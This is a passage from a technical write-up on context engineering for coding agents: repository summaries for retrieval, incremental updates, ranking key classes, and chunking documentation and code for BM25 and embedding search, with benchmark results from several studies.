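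Either way, the cost is trivial with a small model. With GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens, the input alone would cost $50 for the full bottom-up method and about 26 cents for the top 20 files. So it makes sense to use a strong model for a short overview and a cheap one for an index of the whole repository.

### Searching summaries to find code

An overview of 20 modules leaves out most of a large project, but a program can summarize every file and store each summary with the location of its code. When a task arrives, the program compares the query with the summaries and fetches the code for the best matches. The agent can therefore edit the original code, even though the search used summaries.

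Module summaries can help with bug reports that name no code, such as a complaint that customers are paying too much. The code in `promotions.py` may mention only coupons and rates, but a search could match a summary saying that the file reduces the price a customer pays. *Super Library Agent* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries for a similar reason when looking for duplicated functions across several applications, since two functions can do the same job with very different code.

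Tawosi and colleagues use a language model to do the matching in steps. The model first reads a one-line summary of every file and shortlists the relevant ones. It then reads the class and function summaries for those files and chooses which code to read, which to change and what to create. Their program fetches that code for a second model, which writes the fix. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o identified the right file 84.7% of the time and the right function 53.0% of the time. The summaries were on average 79.8% shorter than the code.

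Code-Craft searches with embeddings. Sounthiraraj and colleagues tested it on 7,531 functions in five codebases with 6,594 short queries, comparing embeddings of the raw code with embeddings of the bottom-up summaries. The measure was how often the right function came first:

| Codebase | Functions | Raw code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| libsignal (encryption) | 5,128 | 33.1% | 60.2% |
| ingress-nginx (web traffic) | 1,773 | 33.7% | 59.3% |
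| awesome-llm-apps (AI applications) | 330 | 68.1% | 77.1% |
| newsnow (news) | 256 | 60.8% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model) | 44 | 73.5% | 82.4% |

The test behind the 27-point gain on the largest codebase has a serious flaw. Sounthiraraj and colleagues had a language model write the queries from the same summaries that the search then used, so the queries naturally resemble the summaries more than the code. The embedding model was also small and designed for ordinary sentences, which probably put raw code at a further disadvantage. The test included no comparison with plain summaries of single functions, so it is impossible to tell how much the bottom-up order contributed.

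### A test with real bug reports

Caumartin and colleagues avoided this circularity by using real bug reports as queries. They took 150 tasks in Python, Java and Kotlin from the Long Code Arena benchmark and the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They represented each file in five ways: its path, its raw code, and three kinds of text written by GPT-OSS 20B. A role-aware summary briefly describes the file's main classes and its role in the project. A technical summary is longer and covers interfaces, dependencies and error handling. The third kind is five imaginary bug reports about the file.

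They searched each version with BM25, four embedding models, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. BM25 is a standard keyword method that ranks a text by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Qwen2.5-Coder is a language model that reads the candidates and picks files. The table shows how often the top five results included at least one gold file on SWE-bench Verified. The embedding column averages the four models.

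| Version of the file | Average tokens per repository | BM25 | Embeddings | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 5,800 | 28.4% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Imaginary bug reports | 67,200 | 9.4% | 38.4% | 45.6% |
| Role-aware summary | 79,400 | 44.0% | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| Technical summary | 490,000 | 37.8% | 64.3% | not tested |
| Raw code | 1.66 million | 67.6% | 69.0% | 72.1% |

With embeddings or the largest language model, role-aware summaries nearly matched raw code while using about a twentieth of the tokens. With embeddings on Long Code Arena, they beat raw code by 64% to 60%, a much smaller gain than the 27 points in Code-Craft. The two smaller language models mostly benefited less from summaries, and the 14-billion-parameter one did worse with them than with bare file paths on both benchmarks.

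By contrast, BM25 keyword search lost 24 points on SWE-bench Verified when it searched role-aware summaries instead of code. BM25 also needs no model calls and can index a large repository in seconds, so replacing code with summaries is hard to justify for keyword search. Summaries work better as an addition to the code. When Caumartin and colleagues merged Qwen 32B's rankings from raw code and from role-aware summaries, the hit rate rose to 83.4%.

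Summaries also let a model compare more files at once than raw code does, but in another test they improved the ranking only slightly more than file paths did. The model had to reorder 20 files, which an embedding search had found from their paths, within a prompt of 16,000 tokens. When the prompt contained raw code, only one to five files fit in 85% of the SWE-bench tasks, while all 20 summaries usually fit. Reordering with summaries raised the hit rate from 62.6% to 78.8%, but reordering with paths alone raised it to 78.0%, so the summaries added only 0.8 percentage points.

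The benefit was clearer in Agentless, an existing repair system that follows fixed steps. It already combined path search with code search, and found a gold file in its top six results 89.8% of the time. Adding role-aware summaries raised this to 91.8%, and using them to reorder the results raised it to 94.0%.

### Vague, incomplete and false summaries

A vague summary doesn't distinguish its file from the others. In *RepoSummary*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case when they applied Sun and colleagues' method for summarizing packages to iTrust, a medical records program. One package holds 45 of the program's 137 files, and its summary listed nearly everything the program does. When they used such summaries to trace one feature to its code, they got 69 files, only two of which were correct.

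Their own method groups functions by their connections and by the similarity of their summaries, then describes each group. For the same feature, it returned four files, three of them correct. Folders are a convenient unit to summarize, but the summary of a folder that holds a third of the project is unlikely to be specific. One way to detect vague summaries is to remove the file names and ask a model to match each summary to its file. If it can't, an agent probably won't find the file from its summary either.

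A summary can be accurate but omit names needed for search. For example, it may correctly describe a file as slicing astronomical coordinates but leave out the class `SlicedLowLevelWCS`, so a search for that class won't find the summary. Longer summaries don't reliably fix this. Caumartin and colleagues designed their technical summaries to include identifiers, but BM25 did worse with them on SWE-bench Verified than with the short summaries. Having a parser add the names is safer and requires no model calls. Tawosi and colleagues store class names, attributes and function signatures with their summaries.

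Names in a short summary can also make a file easier to retrieve. For one astropy bug, the faulty file ranked in the top five under BM25 only with the role-aware summary. That summary contained the class name and the relevant coordinate terms in one paragraph, while in the code they were spread across a long file.

False summaries are harder to detect because they can sound as plausible as accurate ones. If `apply_discount` checks a coupon but never changes the price, a model may still write, based on the function's name, that it applies the discount. This is especially bad for an agent fixing that bug, since the summary describes what the code should do and may lead the agent away from the fault. In a bottom-up system, the error can also spread to the summaries of functions that call `apply_discount`.

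A program can catch some errors in summaries. Tawosi and colleagues compare each summary with the syntax tree to check that every class and function has an entry in the right place. This check finds missing and misplaced entries, but not incorrect descriptions of real functions. Better prompts help a little. When Dhulshette and colleagues added an example and a list of required fields to the prompt, the best correctness score for function summaries, as judged by a language model, rose from 0.78 to 0.84 out of 1. The agent still has to read the code before relying on a summary.

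### Rewriting only what has changed

A summary that was accurate when the model wrote it can be wrong a week later. If someone has moved a file it describes, the agent gets an error and searches again, which does little harm. If the file is still there but its code behaves differently, the agent gets no warning. `AGENTS.md` files can go out of date in the same way.

Rewriting every summary after each change is safe but wasteful. Code-Craft has to parse the whole codebase again after any change, which Sounthiraraj and colleagues describe as a significant limitation. The usual remedy is to store each summary with a hash of the code it describes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different one. Sung and colleagues store a one-sentence summary of each chunk of code with the chunk's hash, and call the model again only when the hash has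 changed.

File and package summaries need one more step, because they depend on the summaries below them. For a function, file or package *n*, the program can compute

key(*n*) = hash(code of *n* + summaries directly below *n* + prompt + model name)

where it leaves out the code if the model never sees it at that level. It works from the bottom up and rewrites a summary only if its key differs from the stored one. Including the prompt and the model name means that a change to either also triggers a rewrite.

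In the 1,000-file repository, an edit to one function would require three calls, for the function, its file and its package, instead of 11,100. If the new function summary is identical to the old one, the program can stop after the first call. Models seldom produce the same wording twice, though, so the prompt should include the old summary and an instruction to return it unchanged if it is still accurate.

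Updates require more model calls when summaries follow function calls. When `total` changes, the summary of `checkout` may become wrong even if the code of `checkout` hasn't changed. A hash of that code alone would not detect this, but the key above does because it includes the summary of `total`. However, if 500 functions call a helper, rewording the helper's summary triggers 500 more model calls, then others for the callers of those functions.

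*Vector Graph-Based Repository Understanding for Issue-Driven File Retrieval* (2025) describes a simpler rule of parsing, summarizing and embedding only the changed files after a new commit. This is enough for a search index of individual files, but a system that also shows folder summaries has to update the summary of every folder above a changed file.

Tawosi and colleagues summarized the earliest version of each SWE-bench Lite project and then, for each later task, only the code that had changed since the previous one. This selective updating reduced the code they sent to the model from 605.6 million tokens to 138.6 million. Months can pass between tasks, so a team that updates its summaries after every commit should save a larger share.

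Another option is to leave the old text in place and add a note about what has changed. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025) tested this on a model that had learned a repository during training and then had to name the files relevant to a question. When the changes covered a longer period, short English descriptions of them worked better than the raw edits. Adding notes also suits prompt caching, because a note placed after an overview leaves the overview in the cache. But the notes accumulate, so the program should fold them into the summaries regularly, perhaps once a day.

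Whatever the schedule, the program can compare hashes again just before it shows a summary. If the code has changed since the model described it, a skeleton of the current file is better than the old summary, because a parser can produce one immediately and the names in it will be correct.

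## Selecting key classes and deciding how much code to show

An agent can learn from a module summary that `promotions.py` handles coupons, but it needs the code to see when a coupon applies. RepoMaster therefore also puts the source code of a few key classes into the starting context. In the online shop, these might be `Cart`, which holds a customer's items, and `Coupon`, which represents a discount code.

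### RepoMaster's class score

Wang and colleagues build the class score on top of the module score:

*J*(*c*) = *I*(*μ*(*c*)) + *F*(*c*)/*F*max + *K*(*c*)/*K*max

Here *μ*(*c*) is the module that contains class *c*, and *I* is that module's importance score. *F*(*c*) is the number of methods in the class, and *K*(*c*) is the number of calls to those methods in the repository. *F*max and *K*max are the largest values of *F* and *K* for any class. RepoMaster keeps the ten classes with the highest *J*.

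The last two terms add at most 1 point each, while the module score can reach 10. Suppose that `Cart` has more methods than any other class in the shop, 40, and also receives the most calls, 200:

| Class | Module's score | Methods | Calls | *J*(*c*) | *J*(*c*) with rescaled module score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SettingsError` | 6.2 | 1 | 2 | 6.24 | 1.04 |
| `Cart` | 4.0 | 40 | 200 | 6.00 | 2.65 |
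| `Coupon` | 3.1 | 3 | 30 | 3.33 | 0.73 |

`SettingsError` only reports a missing setting, yet it ranks above the largest and busiest class in the shop because its file has a higher score. No class can outrank one whose file scores more than two points higher. The formula also doesn't limit how many classes come from one file, so ten minor classes in `settings.py` could fill the whole list.

How often this happens depends on how far apart the module scores are, which is hard to predict without the unpublished scales. If nearly all the modules in a project score between 2 and 4, the class terms noticeably affect the order. A simple remedy, shown in the last column, is to divide each module score by the highest one in the project (6.2 here). A limit of two classes per file would also help, since the list would then cover at least five files.

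The two class terms also have problems. The module score already includes calls to a module's functions and classes, so *J* counts calls twice. The method count favors large classes, which also take the most space to show. A class that mainly stores data, such as an `Order` with fields for the customer, items and address, may have hardly any methods and so score close to zero on both terms.

That last bias could matter for fixing bugs. In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) measured which pieces of code a fix needs. They started with the code that Agentless had retrieved for each bug, then removed pieces as long as a model could still write a patch that passed the tests. On average, the model needed only 4.15 of 49.6 pieces. It needed 39.2% of the pieces that defined data classes and types, but 7.2% of the general utilities. Utilities tend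 to receive many calls, so *J* favors code that these fixes rarely needed. The figures cover only the 3,157 of 10,000 sampled bugs for which the search found sufficient context, so they may not hold for harder bugs.

### Checking a ranking against developers' own lists

Like Perin and colleagues, Şora, in *Finding the Right Needles in Hay* (2015), compared a ranking with the main classes that developers name in their documentation. The test covered five Java programs with 337 to 1,266 classes each, and the documentation named 7 to 12 main classes per program.

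Şora ran PageRank on a graph of classes, with an arrow from each class to every class it uses. Each arrow's weight depends on the kind of use. A local variable adds 1, a method call or object creation adds 2, a parameter, return value or field adds 3, and inheritance adds 4. Every arrow also has a weaker arrow in the opposite direction, so a class gains importance both from being used and from using other important classes.

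A small example shows why the second arrow matters. Class A is a program's front end, B does its main work, C is a helper and D is a utility. With arrows in one direction only, the utility comes first:

| Class | One direction | Return arrows at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, front end | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| B, main work | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| C, helper | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| D, utility | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The same fault puts `utils.py` at the top of RepoMaster's dependency feature, and return arrows would be an easy fix there too. On two of the Java programs, the one-way ranking placed 12 of the 17 documented classes in its top 30, and adding half-weight return arrows raised that to all 17. Şora chose the half weight using those two programs, but it also worked on the other three, where the top 30 included 29 of the 31 documented classes.

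The results for shorter lists are less comfortable for RepoMaster:

| Classes kept | Share of documented classes found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 15 | 65% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 96% |

Even a ranking designed for this purpose missed more than half of the main classes when it kept only ten. Some of the other classes in the top ten may also have been important, since Şora judged several undocumented classes to be important. Still, twenty looks like a better cut-off than ten, provided each class takes up less space.

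### Large classes, plain functions and other languages

A very large class can use up a token budget on its own. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) reports an exploratory test with 18 questions about single methods. Showing the full class took 18,661 tokens, a skeleton of the class plus the full text of the method took 2,814, and the method alone took 900. The model answered every question correctly in all three cases. This was almost certain because the questions came from the method's own code, but that doesn't affect the difference in size.

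Wang and colleagues give no rule for large classes, though they limit each interaction with the model to 8,000 tokens, less than half of that 18,661. RepoMaster may shorten such classes. Their printed example of a starting context, for a project that restores old photographs, shows only two key classes, each reduced to its first line and the signature of one method. But the example also shortens the project's README, so they may have made the cuts only for publication. A sensible rule would be to show a class in full up to perhaps 1,500 tokens. For longer classes, a program could show the constructor and the most frequently called methods in full, with signatures for the rest.

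The score also ignores functions defined outside classes. The shop's `total` and `checkout` could never appear among its key classes, however many modules used them. In a repository built mostly from functions, the list would be empty or contain only incidental classes such as `SettingsError`.

The photograph project shows that this can matter even when a repository has many classes. According to its README, users should run a script called `run.py`. The two key classes are `Predictor`, a wrapper for other software, and `Pix2PixHDModel`, which contains the image model. In Wang and colleagues' published log, the agent runs the main script and spends most of its effort on missing model files and libraries. The log is condensed, but it shows no sign that either class helped.

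One way to include functions is to treat each as a class with a single method. Aider doesn't need to do this because it ranks functions and classes together.

RepoMaster discards every file that isn't Python. Tree-sitter would let it read other languages too, but a class is a less natural unit in some of them:

- Java puts nearly all code in classes, usually with one main class per file. Ranking classes is then almost the same as ranking files, and the dominance of the module score does less harm.
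- C has no classes, so functions and data structures have to take their place.
- In Go and Rust, methods stand outside the definition of the type they belong to. In Go they may even be in a different file, so a program has to collect them before it can count or show them.
- C++ projects usually declare a class in a header file and put most of the method bodies elsewhere. The header is close to a ready-made skeleton.

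### Five forms of one class

Suppose that `promotions.py` contains this class:

```python
class Coupon:
    """A discount code that a customer can enter at checkout."""

    def __init__(self, code, percent, min_total=0):
        self.code = code
        self.percent = percent
        self.min_total = min_total

    def applies_to(self, total):
        """Return True if the order is large enough."""
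        return total > self.min_total

    def apply(self, total):
        """Return the total after the discount."""
        if not self.applies_to(total):
            return total
        return round(total * (1 - self.percent / 100), 2)
```

The full source is about 130 tokens, based on the average of 4.17 bytes per token that Sehgal and colleagues found. It has a bug in `applies_to`, which uses `>` instead of `>=`, so a customer whose order exactly meets the minimum gets no discount.

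A program can keep only selected methods, which takes about 45 tokens here:

```python
class Coupon:
    # ... 7 lines omitted
    def applies_to(self, total):
        """Return True if the order is large enough."""
        return total > self.min_total
    # ... 6 lines omitted
```

Jia and colleagues use comments like these to mark each gap and its length. Without them, a model might treat the class as if it had no other methods.

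A skeleton takes about 35 tokens:

```python
class Coupon:
    def __init__(self, code, percent, min_total=0): ...
    def applies_to(self, total): ...
    def apply(self, total): ...
```

Adding the docstrings brings this to about 75 tokens:

```python
class Coupon:
    """A discount code that a customer can enter at checkout."""
    def __init__(self, code, percent, min_total=0): ...
    def applies_to(self, total):
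        """Return True if the order is large enough."""
    def apply(self, total):
        """Return the total after the discount."""
```

Finally, a language model could summarize the class in about 20 tokens: "A discount code that lowers an order's total by a percentage if the order reaches a minimum."

| Form | Tokens | Enough to use the class? | Reveals the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full source | 130 | Yes | Yes |
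| Signatures with docstrings | 75 | Probably | No |
| Selected method | 45 | No, the constructor is missing | Yes |
| Skeleton | 35 | Probably | No |
| Summary | 20 | No | No |

The summary doesn't show the bug because it describes what the class should do. The selected method is the shortest form that allows a repair, but selecting it automatically requires already knowing which method matters.

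Real classes usually have longer methods than this one, so signatures save much more. The 15 classes in Sam-Bodden's main question test averaged 1,124 tokens as full source and 212 as signatures with docstrings, less than a fifth as many.

### What a model can answer from each form

Sam-Bodden took those 15 classes from three Python projects, seaborn (charts), pylint (error checking) and pytest (testing). Each class had its own test file, which supplied three questions about how the class behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the class in one form, without the test file, and could answer "I don't know". GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and a second judge agreed with 94% of its grades.

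Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a much weaker model small enough to run on a laptop, wrote the summaries. Both had a limit of 180 tokens.

| Form | Correct answers out of 45 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 27 | 1,124 |
| Signatures with docstrings | 6 | 212 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 165 |
| Summary by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 4 | 180 |

The model answered 23 questions correctly with the source but not with the summaries, and neither set of summaries let it answer a question it had missed with the source. That gap is far too large to be luck. When Sam-Bodden accounted for questions about the same class being related, the gap was still somewhere between 36 and 67 percentage points. Signatures and summaries differed by only two answers, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

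The length limit probably explains why a much better writer produced no better summaries. A test file checks details such as what happens at exactly the minimum order, and a 180-token summary can't hold many details of a 1,124-token class. A longer summary might do better, but it would soon use as many tokens as the selected methods.

Even the full source left 18 questions unanswered, in some cases because the answer depended on code outside the class. In an earlier pilot, Sam-Bodden took the questions from the source code itself, and the source scored 15 out of 15. Taking questions from the text being tested inflates that text's score, and the search queries in Code-Craft had the same problem.

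### What a model needs to write a patch

The second experiment tested whether a model that has the code it must change also benefits from an outline of the code around it. Sam-Bodden used every task in SWE-bench Verified whose accepted fix changes at least two files. There were 71, and Sam-Bodden dropped one because its accepted fix failed its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the issue and the gold files in one of three versions:

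- **Whole files:** every gold file in full.
- **Edited code plus skeletons:** the functions and classes that the accepted fix changes, in full, with signatures and class skeletons for the rest of each file.
- **Edited code alone:** the same code without the skeletons.

Both shortened versions also kept any non-Python gold files and the code outside functions and classes. Before running the model, Sam-Bodden checked that each version contained all the lines the accepted fix replaces. The model then wrote its edits as pairs of old and new text, and a program turned them into a patch. If the old text didn't match the file, the model got up to two more tries. It could not open other files or run the tests.

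| Version | Issues resolved out of 70 | Average context tokens | Context tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Edited code plus skeletons | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Edited code alone | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The last column shows the total context tokens, including those for failed issues, divided by the number of resolved issues. For whole files, that is 25,426 × 70 / 19.

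Skeletons did not improve the results, contrary to the prediction Sam-Bodden registered before collecting any data. The version with skeletons resolved four issues that the edited code alone did not, but missed six that the edited code alone resolved. A repeat of the edited-code run resolved 23 issues instead of 25, so the two-issue difference is no larger than the variation between runs. But 70 issues are too few to rule out a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a gain of 6 percentage points to a loss of 12.

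The model also had to correct its edits more often when it was shown skeletons. This happened on 24 issues, compared with 15 when it saw the edited code alone and 11 when it saw whole files. It was probably copying lines from the skeletons that didn't match the real file, so a program that shows a skeleton should label it as an outline.

In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden added a list, averaging 215 tokens, of the calls made by the functions to be edited. This version resolved 26 issues, compared with 23 in the repeat run without the list. A gain of three could easily be chance, but the list is so short that it may be worth testing on more issues.

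The comparison with whole files is harder to interpret, because both shortened versions revealed where to edit. A model given two functions from a 2,000-line file has little left to search. Some of the gain from 19 to 25 may come from that hint, and the difference is only marginally significant. The experiment does show that the model rarely needed the rest of the file once it had the right functions. Yang and colleagues found something similar without revealing the locations. In their work, whole functions picked by a trained ranking model scored within two points of whole files at an equal budget.

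Three other limits affect how far the result applies:

- The model received the right files, which a working agent has to find.
- It had one attempt at the fix. An agent that can run tests and open more files might use an outline to decide what to read next, and the experiment gave it no chance to do so.
- The projects are popular and the issues are old. Yang and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because models can often name the files to edit from the issue text alone, perhaps from memory. A model that remembers a project has less need of an outline than one working on private code.

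Jia and colleagues tested the effect of surrounding code on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using locations that Agentless had found. GPT-5.2 resolved 262 tasks when given only the issue and the suspected location, and 266 when also given all the related code that Agentless had retrieved. It resolved 289 when a small model, trained on the earlier measurements of what fixes need, chose which of that code to keep. The three setups ranked in the same order with two other models.

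So surrounding code can help if it is well chosen, but a skeleton may leave out the part that matters. One of these tasks concerned image resolution in the plotting library Matplotlib. The useful code was a single line that any skeleton would have removed, because it was inside a method. It showed how the library calculates its scale.

### Finding code and using a library

In both of Sam-Bodden's experiments, the model already had the right class or the right files. Key classes come from a fixed ranking, so most of them may be irrelevant to the task. The experiments therefore don't establish that a starting context should include the full source of key classes.

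The question test allows a rough comparison at about 1,100 tokens, which is enough to show either one average class in full or five classes as signatures with docstrings. Full source gave 1.8 correct answers per class, while signatures gave 0.4, or 2.0 across five classes. The two choices are therefore about equally good when the program can't identify the class the task involves, even for questions about behavior. When it can, showing the full source gives more than four times as many correct answers about that class as showing its signatures.

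Signatures have a practical advantage when an agent is searching for code. *BLAgent* (2026) describes an agent that identifies the file responsible for a bug. When it read full files, its prompt often quickly outgrew the context window, and single steps sometimes took more than ten minutes. Switching to signature skeletons made it faster and more reliable. This improvement was observed during development but not measured in a comparison, and the agent read files that seemed relevant to the bug rather than a fixed list of key classes.

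The case for including key classes is strongest when the agent is using a library, because it needs exact names and arguments, though a skeleton contains those too. In Aider's example, the model replaces a class's print statements with calls to the project's own logging system. It needs the full text of the class it is changing, but only needs to know how to call the logging system. That seems right for well-named code, though signatures did badly on questions about behavior. For instance, signatures don't show that `Coupon` rounds its result to two decimal places.

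No published experiment compares these choices for the kind of tasks RepoMaster handles. Wang and colleagues never tested it with only the key classes removed. A useful test would run the same tasks with the key classes shown in full, reduced to signatures, and left out.

Until someone does that, signatures with docstrings for about twenty classes look like a better use of the starting context than full source for ten. At the average sizes in Sam-Bodden's sample, they would take about 4,200 tokens instead of 11,200. The program should still include the full source of any class the user names, and the agent can open other classes when it needs them.

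## Splitting documentation into chunks and retrieving the relevant ones

Signatures and summaries leave out details that an agent needs to use software correctly, such as an option's default value or the file it overwrites. Documentation often gives these details, but a full manual may be too long to include in the agent's context, so a program splits it into chunks and retrieves only the relevant ones. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

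### From a long manual to four chunks

Suppose an agent is using a program that restores old photographs, and the program has a manual of 30,000 tokens. Retrieval takes five steps:

1. A retrieval program splits the manual into chunks.
2. It builds an index, which records the words in each chunk, an embedding of each chunk, or both.
3. The agent turns its current subtask into a query.
4. The retrieval program scores every chunk against the query.
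5. It puts the few highest-scoring chunks into the context.

The first two steps happen once for each version of the manual. The others happen again whenever the agent needs to look something up.

RepoMaster handles long text files this way. Wang and colleagues use chunks of 1,000 tokens and keep four. The photo manual would become 30 chunks, and the agent would receive 4,000 tokens, or 13% of the text. Those tokens would fill half of RepoMaster's 8,000-token limit for one interaction, leaving some room for code and error messages.

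RepoMaster doesn't split the README into chunks, because it includes the whole file in the starting context. It uses retrieval only when everything the agent wants to read in one step exceeds 8,000 tokens, so a 3,000-token guide would usually appear in full. This rule is sensible because showing the whole document avoids the risk that ranking will leave out a relevant passage.

RepoMaster writes its queries for the current subtask, which may differ from the user's request. For example, the user may have asked for a restored photo at twice the size, while the agent is now handling an error about an option called `--scale`. A query about that option is more likely to find the right passage than one about the photo. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes how its search for function signatures, which used the text of the programming question as the query, could return functions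 related to the question's goal but different from the ones the code needed.

RepoMaster applies the same method to data tables in CSV files, where it probably works less well. Only the first chunk of a table contains the column names, so the other chunks are rows of unlabeled values. A program could fix this by repeating the column names at the top of every chunk.

RepoMaster's own results give little evidence of whether any of this matters. When Wang and colleagues removed all its methods for shortening code, documents and logs, it succeeded on one fewer of the 54 tasks and used 6% more tokens. Removing its structural analysis instead also lost it one task.

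### Ranking by keywords

BM25 scores a chunk *c* for a query *q* by adding up a contribution from each word *t* in the query:

score(*q*, *c*) = Σ IDF(*t*) · *f* · (*k* + 1) / [*f* + *k* · (1 − *b* + *b* · |*c*|/*L*)]

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |*c*| is the length of the chunk, and *L* is the average chunk length. The constants *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which is higher for rarer words:

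IDF(*t*) = ln[1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)]

*N* is the number of chunks and *n* is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the query is "photo size --scale". Of the manual's 30 chunks, 20 contain "photo", six contain "size" and two contain "--scale". Their IDF values are 0.41, 1.56 and 2.52, so one match on "--scale" counts as much as about six on "photo", even before the formula reduces the value of repeats. All the chunks have the same length, so the other factor in each term's score simplifies to 2.2*f*/(*f* + 1.2).

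| Chunk | "photo" | "size" | "--scale" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line options | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4.67 |
| Getting started | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Preparing large prints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five occurrences of "photo" in the second chunk add only 0.73 points, because the word is common and each repetition counts for less than the one before. The formula also adjusts for length, since a longer text is more likely to contain any given word by chance. A chunk twice as long as the average would score 29% lower for a single match.

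The third chunk shows the main weakness of BM25. It might explain how to "enlarge a picture for printing", which is what the user wants, but it scores zero because it contains none of the query's words.

Retrieval also depends on how the program divides text into words. If it treats `apply_discount` as one word, a query containing "discount" won't match it. Indexing both the full name and its parts avoids this.

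### Ranking by embeddings

An embedding model can match "enlarge a picture" with "photo size" because it gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The program embeds each chunk in advance and embeds the query when it arrives. It then compares the two lists, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, and dividing by it leaves only their directions to affect the score. For a query embedded as (3, 1), a chunk at (6, 2) scores 1 and a chunk at (1, 3) scores 0.6. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, such as 3,072 for one of OpenAI's models.

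Embedding search is worse at finding exact names. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues give the example of moving from a class to the class it extends. This requires one particular identifier, but an embedding search returns approximate matches. Large repositories contain many similarly worded passages, so the right one can be hard to distinguish.

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25 with OpenAI's embeddings on documentation for four less common Python libraries. Each query was a piece of unfinished code together with the output it should produce. BM25 usually placed the right document in the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks, depending on the library and on errors the researchers had added to the documents. OpenAI's embeddings did so for 21% to 72%.

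That gap probably overstates BM25's advantage. Each document contained the code example the task came from, so matching words was unusually easy. When Chen and colleagues deleted the examples, no method found the right document for more than 33% of tasks. In a smaller test where the example differed from the task, BM25 and OpenAI's embeddings did about equally well. When requests involving one of the libraries were written in plain English, BM25 found the right document only 31% of the time.

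Keyword search is therefore the better first choice when the agent has an option name, a function name or an error message to look for. Embeddings are more useful when it has only a description. Queries often mix the two, so a program can run both searches and merge the rankings. One common method scores each chunk 1/(60 + rank) in each search and adds the two scores. A chunk ranked third in both searches would score 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0311 for a chunk ranked first in one and eighth in the other.

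### Where to cut the text

Cutting a manual every 1,000 tokens takes no account of what the text says. In the photo manual, a boundary might fall here:

```text
--scale N    Enlarge the restored photo N times. The default is 1.

======== chunk 12 ends, chunk 13 begins ========

Warning: above 4, the result replaces the original file
unless --backup is also set.
```

An agent that searches for `--scale` gets chunk 12, sets the value to 8 and destroys the user's only copy of the picture. The warning is still in the index, but it doesn't contain the option's name, so BM25 scores it zero for that query.

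One remedy is to overlap the chunks by starting each one before the end of the previous one. With an overlap of 200 tokens, any passage of up to 200 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. The manual then becomes 38 chunks instead of 30, and the index grows by about a quarter. If the agent gets two neighboring chunks, the repeated text also wastes space in its context.

For documentation, splitting at headings is usually better. A program can keep each section whole if it fits in a chunk, combine short neighboring sections, and split long ones between paragraphs. It should avoid splitting a code example or separating a warning from the option it concerns. Reference manuals often give each function its own entry, which makes a natural chunk. In the four libraries Chen and colleagues studied, the average entry length ranged from 140 to 309 tokens. A 1,000-token chunk would hold about three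 to seven entries, most of them irrelevant to a question about one function.

It also helps to start each chunk with a line of context, such as "Command-line options > --scale (continued)". The program can usually copy this line from the headings without calling a model. In the example, it would raise the warning's BM25 score from zero to about 2.2, nearly level with "Getting started". The agent would also see which option the warning is about. The line adds only about ten tokens per chunk, and it helps even when the chunk boundaries are good, because a section called "Limitations" may not contain the name of the feature it describes.

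The best chunk size is less clear. Four thousand tokens can hold four chunks of 1,000 tokens or sixteen of 250. Small chunks waste less space on irrelevant text and can cover more topics, but they are more likely to lack something necessary. Large chunks are harder to represent well with embeddings, because one list of numbers has to represent everything in the chunk.

*How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) collects conflicting advice on chunking from companies that sell or support these tools. Google and Mistral recommend splitting code at natural boundaries, such as functions. Yet Codestral Embed, Mistral's embedding model for code, defaults to windows of 3,000 characters that overlap by 1,000. LlamaIndex, which makes retrieval software, recommends chunks of 1,024 tokens for retrieval in general. According to Wu and colleagues,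 no controlled evaluation supports any of these recommendations.

### Splitting code along its syntax tree

Splitting source files into chunks causes the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a 100-line window may end just after a function's signature, leaving the body in the next chunk. Code is easier to split well than prose because a parser can identify every boundary exactly.

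*cAST* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the syntax tree to choose chunk boundaries. If the whole file fits within the size limit, it becomes one chunk. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the file's top-level parts to a chunk in order, starting a new chunk whenever the next part doesn't fit. If a part is too large for any chunk, the algorithm applies the same procedure to the pieces inside it.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. A file contains 100 characters of imports, a function of 300, and a class with methods of 500, 600 and 300. The imports and the function form the first chunk. The class is too large to keep whole, so its first method becomes the second chunk and the other two methods become the third. No function is split, but the third chunk no longer shows which class its methods belong to. Adding a line with the file path and class name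 to the chunk would restore that information.

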